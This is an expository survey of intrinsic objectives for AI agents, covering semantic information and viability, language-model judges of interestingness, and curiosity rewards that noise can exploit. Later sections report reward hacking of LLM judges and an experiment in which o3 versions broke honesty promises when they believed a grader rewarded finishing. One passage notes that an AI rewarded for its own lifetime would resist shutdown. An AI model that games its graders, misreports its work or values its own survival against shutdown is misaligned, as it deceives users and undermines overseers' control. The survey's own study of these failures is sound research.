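Designers often use intrinsic objectives because they don't yet know what the agent will have to do. Without a decision, there is no value of information to calculate. Sometimes the agent can manage without one. If one signal is a garbled copy of another and costs just as much, the agent should take the ungarbled one, whatever its goal turns out to be. For other pairs, the designer could list the goals the agent might later have and add up the value of a signal for each:

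$$\bar V = \sum_g w_g V_g$$

where $w_g$ is the weight on goal $g$. In the four-state example, suppose the agent will have to answer "Is the state 1?" with probability $w$ and "Is the state 1 or 2?" otherwise. The spotting signal is worth 0.25 whatever $w$ is. The halving signal is worth $0.5(1-w)$, so it is better when $w$ is below one half and worse when $w$ is above it. A distribution over goals is enough to rank the signals, but the ranking depends on the distribution.

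De Lara (2026), in *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable*, shows that every signal is worth at least as much in one decision problem as in another exactly when the first problem amounts to the second plus a separate decision, with the two payoffs added together. So adding a possible goal, without reducing the weights on the others, never makes a signal less valuable. Adding an option to an existing decision can raise or lower a signal's value. The cautious treatment made the second doctor's opinion worth having, but a treatment that cured both illnesses would make both opinions worthless.

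Mutual information already contains a set of weights like these. For a yes-or-no question, consider a decision in which acting gains $1-c$ if the answer is yes and loses $c$ if it is no. Acting is then worthwhile when the probability of yes is above $c$. If $V_c$ is the value of a signal in that decision, its mutual information with the answer is

$$I = \frac{1}{\ln 2}\int_0^1 \frac{V_c}{c(1-c)}\,dc$$

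The choice between leaving the office and staying has this form, with $c = 0.02$. An agent rewarded for bits about whether there is a fire is therefore preparing for every such decision at once. The weights are largest when $c$ is close to 0 or 1, where one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. This weighting is reasonable for an agent that might face any of these decisions, but nobody chose it based on which decisions the agent was likely to face or how much they would matter.

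A designer who knows roughly what the later tasks will be can choose better weights. Someone building an assistant would need weights for many possible human goals, and finding those weights is a large part of the problem. Some researchers think living things have a goal that no designer has to supply, which is to stay alive.

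## The view that meaningful information is what keeps a system in existence

A bacterium that swims towards food tends to outlive one that swims at random, whether or not anyone studies bacteria. In *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018) built a theory of meaning on such facts. They define semantic information as the part of a system's statistical information about its environment that is causally necessary for the system to keep existing.

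They object that economists' measures depend on a goal assigned from outside, so the information may matter only to the scientist who chose the goal. They also set aside teleosemantics because it depends on a system's history, although *The Natural Philosophy of Economic Information* proposes adding evolution back in. They wanted a definition that would apply to any physical system, including a rock or a sample from an alien planet, based only on how the system behaves in its environment.

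### Scrambling what a system knows

The researcher first chooses a system, an environment, a timescale and a viability function $V$, which measures how well the system keeps itself in existence. The next step is to compare two futures. In one, the system starts with its actual correlations with the environment. In the other, the researcher scrambles them, so that each state of the system and each state of the environment is as common as before but the two no longer go together. The viability value of information is the difference at the end of the chosen period:

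$$\Delta V = V_{actual} - V_{scrambled}$$

Kolchinsky and Wolpert give three examples. Swapping rocks between fields would not make them more likely to crumble within a year. Moving hurricanes to other places with warm ocean and cool air would leave them much the same an hour later. But birds that have hidden food in a forest rely on remembering where it is, so more of them would die within a year if they were moved to random surroundings. The value of information is therefore very low for rocks and hurricanes and high for the birds. A hurricane needs a constant supply of energy, as a bird does, but it doesn't need information about where to find it.

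This value shows how much a system's information matters but not which parts of it matter. Suppose an agent knows which of two places holds its food, which is 1 bit, and also has 1,000 bits of information that make no difference to its survival. To separate the two, the researcher scrambles the correlations in part, by merging some states of the environment so that the system can't tell them apart. The amount of semantic information is the smallest mutual information that preserves full viability:

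$$I_{sem} = \min_\phi I_\phi(X;Y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_\phi = V_{actual}$$

Here $X$ is the system, $Y$ is the environment, and $\phi$ is a way of merging the environment's states. The agent in the example has 1 bit of semantic information out of 1,001, so its semantic efficiency, the ratio of the two, is about 0.1%. The semantic content of a system's state is what that state indicates about the environment once the useless correlations are removed. For a bird with a particular memory, this content includes the probability that food is in each hiding place.

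The theory handles the random display and the fire alarm well. Imagine someone who has seen today's pattern and can hear the alarm, and who would die if they stayed inside during a fire. Scrambling what they know about the pattern would not affect their survival, but scrambling the link between alarm and fire would make them leave on the wrong days, so they could die in a fire. Of their 8.08 bits of information, only the 0.08 from the alarm are semantic. The theory also ranks the alarm above a light that shows whether a decorative lamp is on, which the philosophers' accounts did not do.

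### Food in one of five places

Kolchinsky and Wolpert worked through a small example. An agent starts in the middle of a row of five locations, and food is equally likely to be in any of them. The agent knows where the food is, walks towards it and eats once the food is within one location. If the agent goes five steps without eating, it dies.

The agent starts with $\log_2 5$, or 2.32 bits, of information about the food. But if the food is in any of the three middle locations, the agent can reach it at once, so it loses nothing by confusing them. It only needs to know whether the food is at the left end, at the right end or in between:

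$$-(0.2\log_2 0.2 + 0.6\log_2 0.6 + 0.2\log_2 0.2) \approx 1.37 \text{ bits}$$

Its semantic efficiency is therefore about 0.6.

The value of the information is 22.1 bits. It is in bits because Kolchinsky and Wolpert define viability as the negative of the entropy of the system's states, $V = -H(X)$. They assign death 100 bits of entropy, since there are far more ways to be dead than alive. A higher figure would have made the information more valuable.

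They also compare this value with the minimum energy physically needed to acquire the information. The ratio is 9.5 here, but it can be enormous. Suppose a hamburger containing a million joules is in one of two places, and an agent has time to visit only one. Knowing where the hamburger is gains the agent half a million joules on average, while acquiring that one bit at room temperature takes a minimum of about $3 \times 10^{-21}$ joules.

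The value can also be negative. In another version, the agent walks away from where it believes the food is. It starves whenever the food is at either end, whereas with scrambled information it sometimes reaches the food by mistake. The value of its information is −13.7 bits, although the amount of semantic information is still 1.37 bits. Kolchinsky and Wolpert see negative value as a way for information to misrepresent the world. This is an odd case of misrepresentation, because the agent's belief about the food's location is correct and the error is in how it acts on that belief.

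The viability value also differs from the value of information in a decision. A scrambled agent doesn't know that its information is worthless, so it heads for the wrong place and never turns back. An agent that knew it had no information could step left, then check the right end, and would almost always find the food within three steps. The decision value of knowing the location is therefore close to zero in this example, and nearly all of the 22.1 bits come from the harm of trusting false information.

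### A forager with a faulty sensor

Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues, including Kolchinsky, tested the theory on a standard type of ecological model in *Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents* (2023). A simulated forager moves across a flat area at constant speed, burning fuel as it goes. Pieces of food appear in random places and later decay. When food comes within the sensor's range, $R$, the forager turns and moves towards it until it is within a shorter collection distance, $r$. The forager dies when it runs out of fuel, and its viability is its expected lifetime.

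The team scrambled the forager's information by adding noise to the direction it received from the sensor. At noise level $\eta$, the error was equally likely to be anything up to $180\eta$ degrees to either side, so the direction was exact at 0 and completely random at 1. Each detection provided $\log_2(1/\eta)$ bits. The team simulated 10,000 lives at each of 200 noise levels.

At first, more noise made almost no difference to how long the foragers lived. On this plateau, they were losing information they didn't need. Past a critical level, their lifetimes fell sharply. Sowinski and colleagues call this point the semantic threshold and derive it from the forager's geometry:

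$$\eta_c = \frac{1}{\pi}\arcsin\frac{r}{R}$$

If the sensor reaches twice as far as the forager can collect, the forager can be wrong by 30 degrees and still pass close enough to the food. The critical noise level is then 1/6, so the forager needs $\log_2 6$, or 2.58 bits, from each detection. If the sensor reaches ten times as far, the forager can be wrong by only about 6 degrees and needs 4.97 bits.

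The threshold stayed the same when the team changed the forager's speed or its way of searching, although lifetimes depended on speed and the amount of food. A forager that covers enough ground in a rich enough environment can live almost indefinitely with a useless sensor, so information about direction has hardly any value there.

The plateau is not perfectly flat, because even a small error makes the path to the food slightly longer. Once the sensor is accurate, each further bit cuts the extra distance to about a quarter of what it was, but never to zero. The strict definition allows no loss of viability, so the forager would need infinitely many bits. The amount of semantic information is finite only if the researcher decides how much loss to ignore.

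The experiment is a good check on the method because it gave a sensible answer to a problem that one can solve independently. But the threshold follows from simple geometry, so the experiment is weak evidence that people can use the theory to find meaning in systems they don't already understand.

### Bacteria, daisies and synthetic cells

Brand, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Information in MC*, considered the forager too simple and simulated a bacterium on a grid. It counts the food particles on its own square and the eight around it, up to a maximum of nine. If the count falls or is zero, it moves at random. Otherwise it keeps going straight. The team limited how high the bacterium could count, ran 20,000 simulations, and measured viability as the share of bacteria still alive. If a 10% loss of viability was allowed, a bacterium needed to count only to three where food was scarcest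 and to four where there was more. With more food around, a low limit on counting hides the differences that the bacterium uses to find its way.

The theory is much harder to apply to larger systems. In *Exo-Daisy World*, Sowinski, Ghoshal and Frank (2024) modelled a planet where black and white daisies keep the temperature comfortable by absorbing or reflecting light. They left out the scrambling because testing every intervention is computationally infeasible for all but the smallest systems. Without it, they could measure how closely the daisies and the planet were correlated, but not which correlations kept the daisies alive. *The Physics of Life* (Bartlett, Eckford and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless lists this model among those with semantic thresholds.

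Researchers have also applied the theory to synthetic cells, which are cell-like structures that chemists assemble from molecules. Ruzzante, Del Moro and Magarini (2023), in *Synthetic Cells Extract Semantic Information From Their Environment*, simulated a cell that releases a toxic drug when it detects a chemical from cancer cells. Stano (2023), in *Chemical Systems for Wetware Artificial Life*, reports that such a cell shared 2.32 bits with its environment, of which 1.92 were semantic. Five equally likely conditions would give these figures if the cell could confuse two of them without losing viability. "Viability" here meant producing the drug, which is the designer's goal and does not help keep the cell in existence.

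Stano wrote in 2023 that laboratory experiments were still missing. Bartlett and colleagues propose several, including one that uses self-copying molecules in a flow reactor. The light would alternate between two kinds, each favouring a different molecule. If the mixture kept some trace of the previous light, and that light helped predict the next, the molecules could multiply faster. The gain would be proportional to the mutual information between successive conditions, much as it is for Kelly's gambler.

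Synthetic cells may also become better test subjects. Quanta Magazine describes one, built by Kate Adamala's team, that has a system for copying its DNA and passing it on to daughter cells. If a synthetic cell could maintain itself, researchers could measure its viability by whether it survived instead of by how well it did a job.

### Survival as a reward

Kolchinsky and Wolpert proposed a definition of meaning rather than a reward for AI, but a designer who wanted an agent to seek meaningful information might try to use one of their measures as an intrinsic objective.

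Rewarding an agent for the amount of semantic information it has would work badly. If the agent in the row of five locations could reach food two locations away, it would never need to know where the food was, and its semantic information would be zero. If it had to stand on the food to eat it, all 2.32 bits would be semantic. The agent would therefore get more reward where small mistakes were fatal, and the agent that walks away from food would get as much reward as the one that finds it. Rewarding the value of information has a similar flaw, because an agent can increase that value by making life without the information worse.

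Both rewards also need counterfactual runs. The designer must know how the agent would have fared if its information had been scrambled, but outside a simulation the agent has only one life. It could use a model of the world to estimate the other outcomes, but the model would have to be accurate. The number of possible interventions also grows very quickly with the number of environment states. There are 52 ways to merge five states, 115,975 ways to merge ten, and about 52 trillion ways to merge twenty.

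A designer could avoid these problems by rewarding viability itself. With the default function, this means rewarding the agent for keeping the entropy of its own states low. Kolchinsky and Wolpert chose that function because a system with high entropy is unlikely to be in any small set of states, and the states in which an organism is alive are a tiny fraction of all its possible states. They derive an approximate limit:

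$$P(\text{viable}) \lesssim \frac{\log_2 N - H(X)}{\log_2 N - \log_2 N_{viable}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of possible states and $N_{viable}$ is the number in which the system can maintain itself. If there are $2^{100}$ states, of which $2^{10}$ are viable, and the entropy is 55 bits, the chance of being in a viable state is at most about one half.

A system must have low entropy to stay alive, but low entropy doesn't guarantee that it is alive. Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge this, and note that a human and a rhinoceros both have low entropy. A process that reliably turned people into rhinoceroses therefore need not reduce viability at all. For an AI, the default function would favour simply staying in a predictable state. Recording the random display would add 8 bits of entropy to an agent's memory, while keeping the memory blank would add none. Schmidhuber's dark room, which offers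 a curious agent nothing to learn, would be close to ideal under this function.

Expected lifetime is a more sensible measure, but an AI rewarded for its own lifetime would value its own survival, so being switched off would always be a loss to it. An AI with another goal can also have a reason to avoid being switched off, since it usually has to exist to achieve that goal, but it could accept being switched off if that served the goal better.

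Some researchers want AI systems to look after themselves to some extent. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) proposes four kinds of condition that let an agent carry out its mission, one of which is that it acts to restore the resources it needs for its vital functions. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) goes further and asks whether an agent's standards of success come from the agent itself, as an organism's come from its need to stay alive. In the first proposal, survival serves a mission that someone else can change or end, which an agent whose standards came only from its own survival would not have.

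Under this theory, the knowledge stored in today's AI systems also has little meaning. A company keeps its chatbot running whether or not a particular medical answer is right. As with the hurricane, scrambling the chatbot's medical knowledge would not change its chance of still existing an hour later, though it could do great harm to the people who rely on it.

A designer could instead reward the AI for a person's viability. The AI would then have a reason to warn the person about a fire and to stop them from climbing mountains, but none to pass on news from a friend unless it affected how long the person would live. What counts as meaningful also depends on the period over which viability is measured. Evidence that smoking causes cancer is almost meaningless over one afternoon, because it hardly affects who is alive by evening, and meaningless over 200 years, because nobody will be alive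 either way. Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest choosing a period between about a tenth of a second and 100 years for humans, but what is meaningful varies greatly within that range.

### Who chooses the viability function

Kolchinsky and Wolpert can answer many of these objections by pointing out that low entropy is only their default. They designed the theory so that researchers could choose other viability functions, and researchers have done so:

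| System | What counts as viability |
|---|---|
| Agent in a row of five locations | low entropy of its states |
| Forager | expected lifetime |
| Bacterium | share of simulations in which it is still alive |
| Daisies | share of the habitable area they cover |
| Synthetic cell | producing a toxin |
| Drug delivery system | how well the drug works at a given dose |

The last comes from *On Drug Delivery System Parameter Optimisation via Semantic Information Theory* (Lekić, Zoofaghari and colleagues, 2025), which studies how much of a drug can be left out without weakening its effect. The question is useful, but the patient and the doctor are the ones who care about the answer.

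This freedom weakens the claim that the meaning comes from the system itself. Kolchinsky and Wolpert criticised economists for assigning goals from outside, yet they acknowledge that the viability function is "exogenously determined by the scientist". Later papers, including two that Kolchinsky co-wrote, are less cautious. Sowinski and colleagues call viability "endogenously defined", and Bartlett and colleagues deny that it is an externally imposed utility function. Their position is easier to defend for the forager's lifetime than for the toxin, but even with the forager, someone chose to measure average lifetime and to treat a small loss as unimportant.

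Kolchinsky and Wolpert give three reasons why a viability function still differs from an ordinary utility function. It has to be defined for every physical system, from a rock to a galaxy. It captures existence, which an agent needs to achieve nearly any goal. And it may one day be derivable from the dynamics of the system and its environment, for example from the states they tend to settle into.

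The first reason applies to low entropy but not to producing a toxin. The third is a hope that nobody has yet fulfilled in the general case. The second is the strongest, and it explains why survival is a reasonable starting point when a designer knows nothing else about an agent's goals. But it covers only what those goals have in common. People accept shorter lives for their children, their work or their pleasures, and information about those things matters to them too.

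A designer could choose a function that measures how well a person's life is going. Scrambling would then show which information contributes to that person's life, including news from friends. But as with Cannell's proposal to empower people, someone would first have to find out what the person values.

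## The view that usefulness must be learned from human judgement

A designer who can't write down what people value could try to learn it from what people have written and chosen. People have written far more about fires than about the indicator lights on decorative lamps. A language model trained on that writing could probably rank a fire alarm above one of those lights without being given a formula for importance.

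Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) made the best-known case for this approach in machine learning. Their paper, *OMNI*, is about open-ended learning, in which an agent keeps acquiring new skills without a final goal. Such an agent could practise infinitely many tasks, and ruling out the ones it can't learn still leaves too many. For example, a household robot could spend forever learning to arrange the silverware in slightly new ways. Zhang and colleagues argued that every formula for interestingness had failed in a similar way, because an agent that optimises the formula finds trivial ways to score well. People can often see that a task is pointless without being able to define why, and the paper argued that language models have learned this ability from human writing.

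### How OMNI chooses tasks

OMNI first measures learning progress, or how fast the agent's success rate on each task is changing. This is related to compression progress, but it tracks success at tasks instead of the length of descriptions. OMNI compares a recent average of the success rate with a slower-moving one and gives the agent more practice on tasks where the difference is large. Tasks the agent has mastered or always fails get little practice. A falling success rate also counts, so the agent returns to skills it is forgetting.

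The program then gives a language model a list of what the agent already does well and asks which other tasks people would find interesting to learn next. The chance of practising task $i$ is

$$P(i) = \frac{m_i\,\ell_i}{\sum_j m_j\,\ell_j}$$

where $\ell_i$ is the weight the task earns from learning progress, and $m_i$ is 1 if the language model considers the task interesting and 0.001 if it considers it boring. Suppose 15 interesting tasks and 90 boring ones all show equal progress. Without the language model, the agent would spend 86% of its practice on boring tasks. With it, the share falls to 0.6%.

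Those were the numbers of interesting and boring tasks in the first experiment, which used Crafter, a two-dimensional version of *Minecraft*. The interesting tasks included collecting wood and making a stone pickaxe. The boring ones were repeats, such as collecting wood five times. Zhang and colleagues also added 1,023 tasks that the agent always failed. The second experiment used BabyAI, a grid world with 1,364 kinds of written instruction, such as going to a ball and then opening a door. The table shows how many tasks the agents learned to do at least 20% of the time:

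| How the program chose tasks | Crafter, all tasks | Crafter, interesting tasks | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| By learning progress | 55 | 9 | 4 |
| By learning progress and a language model | 82 | 14 | 8 |

The agents trained with the language model learned more tasks overall in Crafter, even when the count included the boring ones. In a third experiment, set in a simulated kitchen, GPT-4 proposed the tasks, which were not fixed in advance, and wrote the code that checked whether the agent had succeeded. The agents trained with the language model again learned more than those trained with either of the other methods.

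A filter built from the designers' own labels did hardly better than the language model, GPT-3. But in Crafter the designers had decided in advance that repeats were boring, and their prompt gave GPT-3 examples of how to choose. The result shows that GPT-3 could recognise near-duplicates, which is much easier than recognising what is worth learning.

In *OMNI-EPIC*, one of several successors to *OMNI*, Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024) had language models write whole environments in code, including the obstacles, physics and reward. For example, a simulated robot learned to cross a bridge with moving segments, and a later task combined moving segments with gaps. Before training began on a new task, a language model compared it with the most similar earlier ones and could reject it as uninteresting. When the researchers removed this check and stopped asking for interesting tasks, the system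 produced a narrower range of tasks and did worse on a measure of progress that counted only tasks that were new, solved and interesting. However, a language model also decided which tasks were interesting for that measure, so the range of tasks is the better evidence.

### Do the models agree with people?

Neither project compared the models' judgements of interest with ratings from people. In *A Matter of Interest*, Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for mathematics, asking 63 people with some college mathematics and 12 language models to rate the same problems, which were based on school competitions. Each model's average ratings accounted for between 48% and 78% of the variation in people's average ratings. Ratings from one half of the participants accounted for 72% of the variation in the other half's, so the best models predicted the average about as well as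 another group of people would.

The models were worse at matching the spread of opinion, because most gave nearly the same answer each time while people disagreed. Reasoning models' ratings of how interesting a problem was also matched their ratings of its difficulty almost exactly, much more closely than people's did. When Mishra and colleagues asked what makes a problem interesting in general, competitors at the International Mathematical Olympiad gave a wide range of answers that few models reproduced.

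Agreement was also much weaker on problems written by language models. The best model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.34, which is low enough to have arisen by chance, compared with roughly 0.7 to 0.9 on the original problems. This matters for systems like OMNI-EPIC, which choose among tasks that a language model has invented.

Even a good prediction of the average may not suit a particular person. Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *TIGER*, asked two PhD researchers and three language models to rate the same 2,000 research ideas. They then trained a separate predictor on each set of ratings and tested how often it picked the idea that a given researcher preferred from a pair:

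| Source of the training ratings | First researcher | Second researcher |
|---|---|---|
| The researcher's own | 77% | 80% |
| The other researcher's | 75% | 75% |
| A language model's | 54–67% | 46–62% |

One of the language models matched the second researcher's judgements less than half the time, which is worse than guessing. Some of the gap may arise because the researchers gave one overall rating, while the language models scored novelty, feasibility and several other qualities separately. Two people are also too few to show how much researchers in general agree. Still, the comparison is a good reason not to assume that a language model's opinion can stand in for a particular person's.

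### What mathematicians single out

People also show what they find interesting through their choices. Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, studied Mathlib, a large mathematics library of computer-checked proofs. Its contributors mark some theorems as the main results of a file, curators put some on lists of important theorems, and some have names, such as Fermat's little theorem. Gangloff treated marking, listing and naming as separate judgements of interest.

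For every theorem, Gangloff measured features such as the length of the statement, the length of the proof, the number of steps in the chain of earlier results beneath it and the mix of subfields those results came from. A statistical model then learned how much weight each feature should have to predict what people had singled out. The scores below are the chance that a method ranks a singled-out theorem above another from the same subfield, so 0.5 is no better than guessing:

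| Method | Marked as main | On a curated list | Named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio of proof length to statement length | 0.685 | 0.666 | 0.693 |
| Use in later proofs | 0.581 | 0.630 | 0.634 |
| All features available once someone has proved the theorem | 0.783 | 0.833 | 0.830 |
| Language-model judge, shown the statement | 0.759 | 0.814 | 0.767 |
| Features and judge together | 0.813 | 0.871 | 0.844 |

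The ratio in the first row resembles compression, since it favours a short statement that sums up a long argument. It does much better than guessing but clearly worse than the full set of features. Adding later use to the full set made no difference, so an agent would not have to wait to see which theorems others relied on.

The judge was at a disadvantage because it had not been given the proofs. When Gangloff added them, the judge matched the features on main results and named theorems, and did better than them on curated lists. Gangloff attributes this lead to the judge's knowledge of the canon, the results that mathematicians teach, survey and treat as landmarks. No measurement of a theorem and its proof contains that information. The judge had no such lead on named theorems, which suggests that it was not simply recognising famous statements.

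To find out how much of the judgement was common to everyone, Gangloff fitted one set of weights to all three practices and compared it with weights fitted to each. On main results, the common weights scored 0.758 and the separate weights 0.783. Measured from the guessing level, the common weights therefore kept

$$\frac{0.758 - 0.5}{0.783 - 0.5} \approx 91\%$$

of the signal. They kept 99% for curated lists and 98% for named theorems. Giving each subfield its own weights didn't help, so algebraists and probabilists seem to value the same things, at least among those Gangloff measured. Individual authors of research papers did have tastes of their own, which were stable but small.

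These results support only part of the case for OMNI. No single measure captured what mathematicians value, as Zhang and colleagues would expect. But a weighted sum of simple measurements did about as well as a language model, so a formula can capture much of this judgement once people's choices have been used to set its weights. The choices also show what interests mathematicians, which is narrower than what is useful. Gangloff notes that scientists value mathematics for what it lets them model, compute or predict.

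The method worked poorly on definitions. The features scored 0.609 at picking out the main ones, and the judge scored only 0.549. Later use was the best predictor, at 0.677. The value of a definition depends on how people later use it, whereas much of a theorem's value is clear from its statement and proof.

### Where human intuition has not been

Herrmann and Schmidhuber accept that OMNI works in practice but doubt that it can guide a machine far beyond what people already know. Besides arguing that what teaches a person need not teach a machine, they argue that a language model has no special insight into what it is about to learn, so it can judge data only by an outside rule of thumb. They add that it may be unable to tell a promising direction from a dead end in areas "that human intuition has not yet charted".

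OMNI partly answers the first point, because learning progress measures what the agent itself is learning and the language model only chooses among the tasks where the agent is making progress. OMNI could still reject a task that would teach the machine a lot but looks dull to people. That is a serious drawback if the aim is a machine that keeps improving by itself, but a preference for what people care about is the reason to consult the model when the aim is to find what people mean by useful information.

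Some evidence supports the worry about uncharted areas. Models agreed poorly with people about machine-written problems, and Gangloff's judge did little better than guessing on definitions, which introduce new concepts into mathematics. But the same judge was no worse at finding the main results of papers posted after its release than those of older papers. New concepts seem to be harder for models to judge than new results in familiar fields.

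### Learning to please the judge

In the Crafter and BabyAI experiments, the agent had almost no way to influence the judge. It earned its reward by completing tasks in the game, and the language model only helped choose which tasks the agent practised. The risk is greater when a developer trains a model to produce whatever the judge scores highly.

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, applied this approach to research ideas. They trained a judge on about 720,000 pairs of papers, each from the same field and period, to predict which paper had more citations. The judge was right on 77% of new pairs. They then rewarded another model for proposing ideas that the judge preferred. Three other language models preferred the trained model's ideas to the original model's in 81.5% of comparisons. But the win rate was still 73% when the judge used for training had not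 itself been trained on citations, so much of the improvement may come from qualities that language models generally rate highly. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested the ideas in experiments.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a simple model of the problem:

$$J = r_{true} + B + \epsilon$$

Here $J$ is the judge's score, $r_{true}$ is the real quality of the answer, $B$ is the effect of the judge's biases, such as a preference for long answers, and $\epsilon$ is noise. Training rewards a rise in $B$ as much as a rise in real quality. A judge that is fairly accurate on ordinary answers can therefore become inaccurate once a model has learned to exploit its biases.

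*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automatic optimiser that rewrote the instructions for a system whose explanations a language model graded. The judge gave great weight to certain keywords, which the optimiser exploited by having the system open every explanation with a block of them. The pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80%, although the added text meant nothing.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured the effect during training. They trained a small language model to answer medical and scientific questions, while another model, the judge, marked each answer against a checklist for that question. A panel of three stronger models, which had no part in the training, checked the marks. With a weak judge, the reward kept rising while the panel's scores levelled off. In the medical training, all three panel models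 rejected 39% of the checklist items the model had newly earned credit for early on, and 65% by the end. With a strong judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

The strong judge did not solve the problem, though. The panel preferred the trained model's medical answers on 85.8% of questions when it had the checklist, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when it did not. The trained model's answers were more complete but also less accurate, less relevant and much longer. About 90% of the weight in the checklists was for including something, and very little was for avoiding errors or padding. A checklist is a written formula for quality, so this is the failure that Zhang and colleagues expected of formulas. But the panel also consisted of language models, so people might not have seen the same decline.

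Developers can make judges harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a training method that leaves out a random part of the checklist at each step, so that the model can't rely on any one item. This narrowed but did not close the gap between the training judge and a better one. Gu and colleagues had another model rewrite each idea in neutral language before scoring it, so that polished wording would not earn a reward. They then asked the two researchers themselves to compare the results with ideas from GPT-4.1. One preferred the personalised ideas in 19 of 30 pairs and the other in 17 of 30, which is encouraging but not far from an even split.

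A more capable model might also work out what its judge rewards and aim for that directly. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested for this in versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. They trained copies of each version on invented documents to give them opposite beliefs about what the automated grader rewarded. The models then had to choose between keeping a promise to be honest and breaking it to finish a task. A version from late in the run broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The experiment did not involve judgements of what is interesting, but a model with the same tendency could learn to propose whatever it expected its judge to call interesting.

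## Whether the objectives reward noise and manufactured puzzles

A reward computed by formula has no judge whose biases a model can exploit, but an agent can still earn it from things nobody wants it to learn. Random noise is the oldest example. Another is a puzzle that the agent sets up for itself and can solve, but whose solution is of no use to anyone.

### Why noise never gets boring

Let $s'$ be the next observation, $\hat s$ the agent's prediction, and $\mu$ the average of everything that could have come next. The expected squared error then has two parts:

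$$\mathbb{E}\|s'-\hat s\|^2 = \|\mu-\hat s\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\|s'-\mu\|^2$$

Learning reduces only the first part. The second is the randomness of the outcome.

Suppose an agent looks at the random display and the door plate, and starts by predicting 0.5 for each of the 8 bits. Its squared error is 8 × 0.25 = 2 for each object. Once it has learned the code on the plate, its error there falls to zero, but its error at the display stays at 2 however many times it looks. An agent rewarded for prediction error therefore stops looking at the plate and keeps looking at the display. This is the noisy-TV problem, named after a television that shows static. The problem emerged soon after the first curious agents, according to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021).

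In 2017 Deepak Pathak and colleagues tried to remove the noise by changing what the agent predicts. They trained a network to infer from two successive observations which action the agent had taken between them. This task requires only the features of the scene that the agent's actions affect, so the network can ignore a television playing in the corner. The agent then earned reward only for errors in predicting these inverse-dynamics features.

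This fails if the agent holds the remote control, as Yuri Burda and colleagues showed in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018). To tell whether the agent has pressed the button, the network has to detect that the picture has changed, so its features must include something about each picture. The next picture is random, so the agent can't predict those features and can produce a new prediction error by pressing the button again. Burda and colleagues concluded that an agent that is itself the source of randomness can reward itself without making progress. Empowerment does not have this problem, because a button that switches the screen to a random picture adds at most 1 bit, however large the screen is.

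### Rewarding improvement

Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, returned to Schmidhuber's idea of rewarding improvement. In their method, learning progress monitoring, one network predicts the next observation. A second network predicts how large the first one's error would have been before its latest round of training. The reward is the difference:

$$r_{int} = \mathbb{E}[\log e_{old}] - \log e_{new}$$

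Here $e$ is the mean squared error. If the error in some situation falls from 0.4 to 0.2, the agent receives a reward of $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. For static, the old and new errors are the same on average, so the reward is about zero.

Hou and colleagues proved, under simplifying assumptions, that this reward is at least a fixed multiple of the information gain and that the two reach zero together. They describe the reward as rising and falling with information gain, but their proof does not show that a larger reward always means a larger gain.

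The first test of learning progress monitoring used images of handwritten digits. A 0 was always followed by the same 0, while a 1 was followed by a random digit from 2 to 9. The reward for both fell to zero after about 150 steps. With a rival method, which estimates the noise and subtracts it from the prediction error, this took about 400 steps, and the random digits earned more reward until then. With a third method, which rewards observations that differ from earlier ones, the random digits earned more reward throughout.

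One version of a three-room maze with 2,176 possible positions had a wall of flickering pixels, and another showed the agent a random photograph whenever it chose to stand still. Agents using learning progress visited an average of 1,348 positions across these two versions and one without noise, 7.6% more than agents using the next-best method.

Hou and colleagues also used a simulated car that has to build up speed to climb a hill. In the noisy version, the agent had an extra control that froze the car and replaced its readings with random numbers, much like a remote control. The table shows how much of the range of positions and speeds the agents explored:

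| What the agent earned reward for | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in predicting inverse-dynamics features | 90.9% | 12.8% |
| Disagreement among several models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Unfamiliar observations (random network distillation) | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Error minus estimated noise | 33.0% | 13.2% |
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% |

The 2017 method still fails badly when the agent can trigger the noise. Learning progress did best in the noisy version, but its lead over disagreement is uncertain because its results varied a lot across five runs. Without noise, it was well behind the leaders.

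On Atari games, adding noise lowered the scores of agents that used learning progress by less than 5%. In *Space Invaders*, the method that did best without noise scored nothing with it. Learning progress also helped in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where agents using it began to score within 20 million steps, less than half as many as random network distillation needed.

### Estimating what can't be learned

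*Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) compares the agent's current error with the error that would remain after unlimited training. The remaining error isn't known in advance, so a second network, the critic, learns to estimate it for each situation. The reward is the current error minus the critic's estimate. If the critic underestimates the remaining error in a noisy place, the agent keeps returning there, which gives the critic more data to correct its estimate.

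Their test was a grid of 900 cells. Half the cells always showed the same pattern of 200 bits, and the other half showed 200 fresh random bits at every visit. After 35,000 steps, Bhaskara and Wang measured how well the agent's model predicted the fixed patterns:

| How the agent explored | Error on fixed patterns |
|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| Random network distillation, given the patterns | 6.84 |
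| Fewest visits | 5.59 |
| One-step improvement | 2.94 |
| Moving at random | 2.35 |
| Random network distillation, given the positions | 2.22 |
| Curiosity-Critic | 1.86 |
| Same reward, with the true noise level known | 1.74 |

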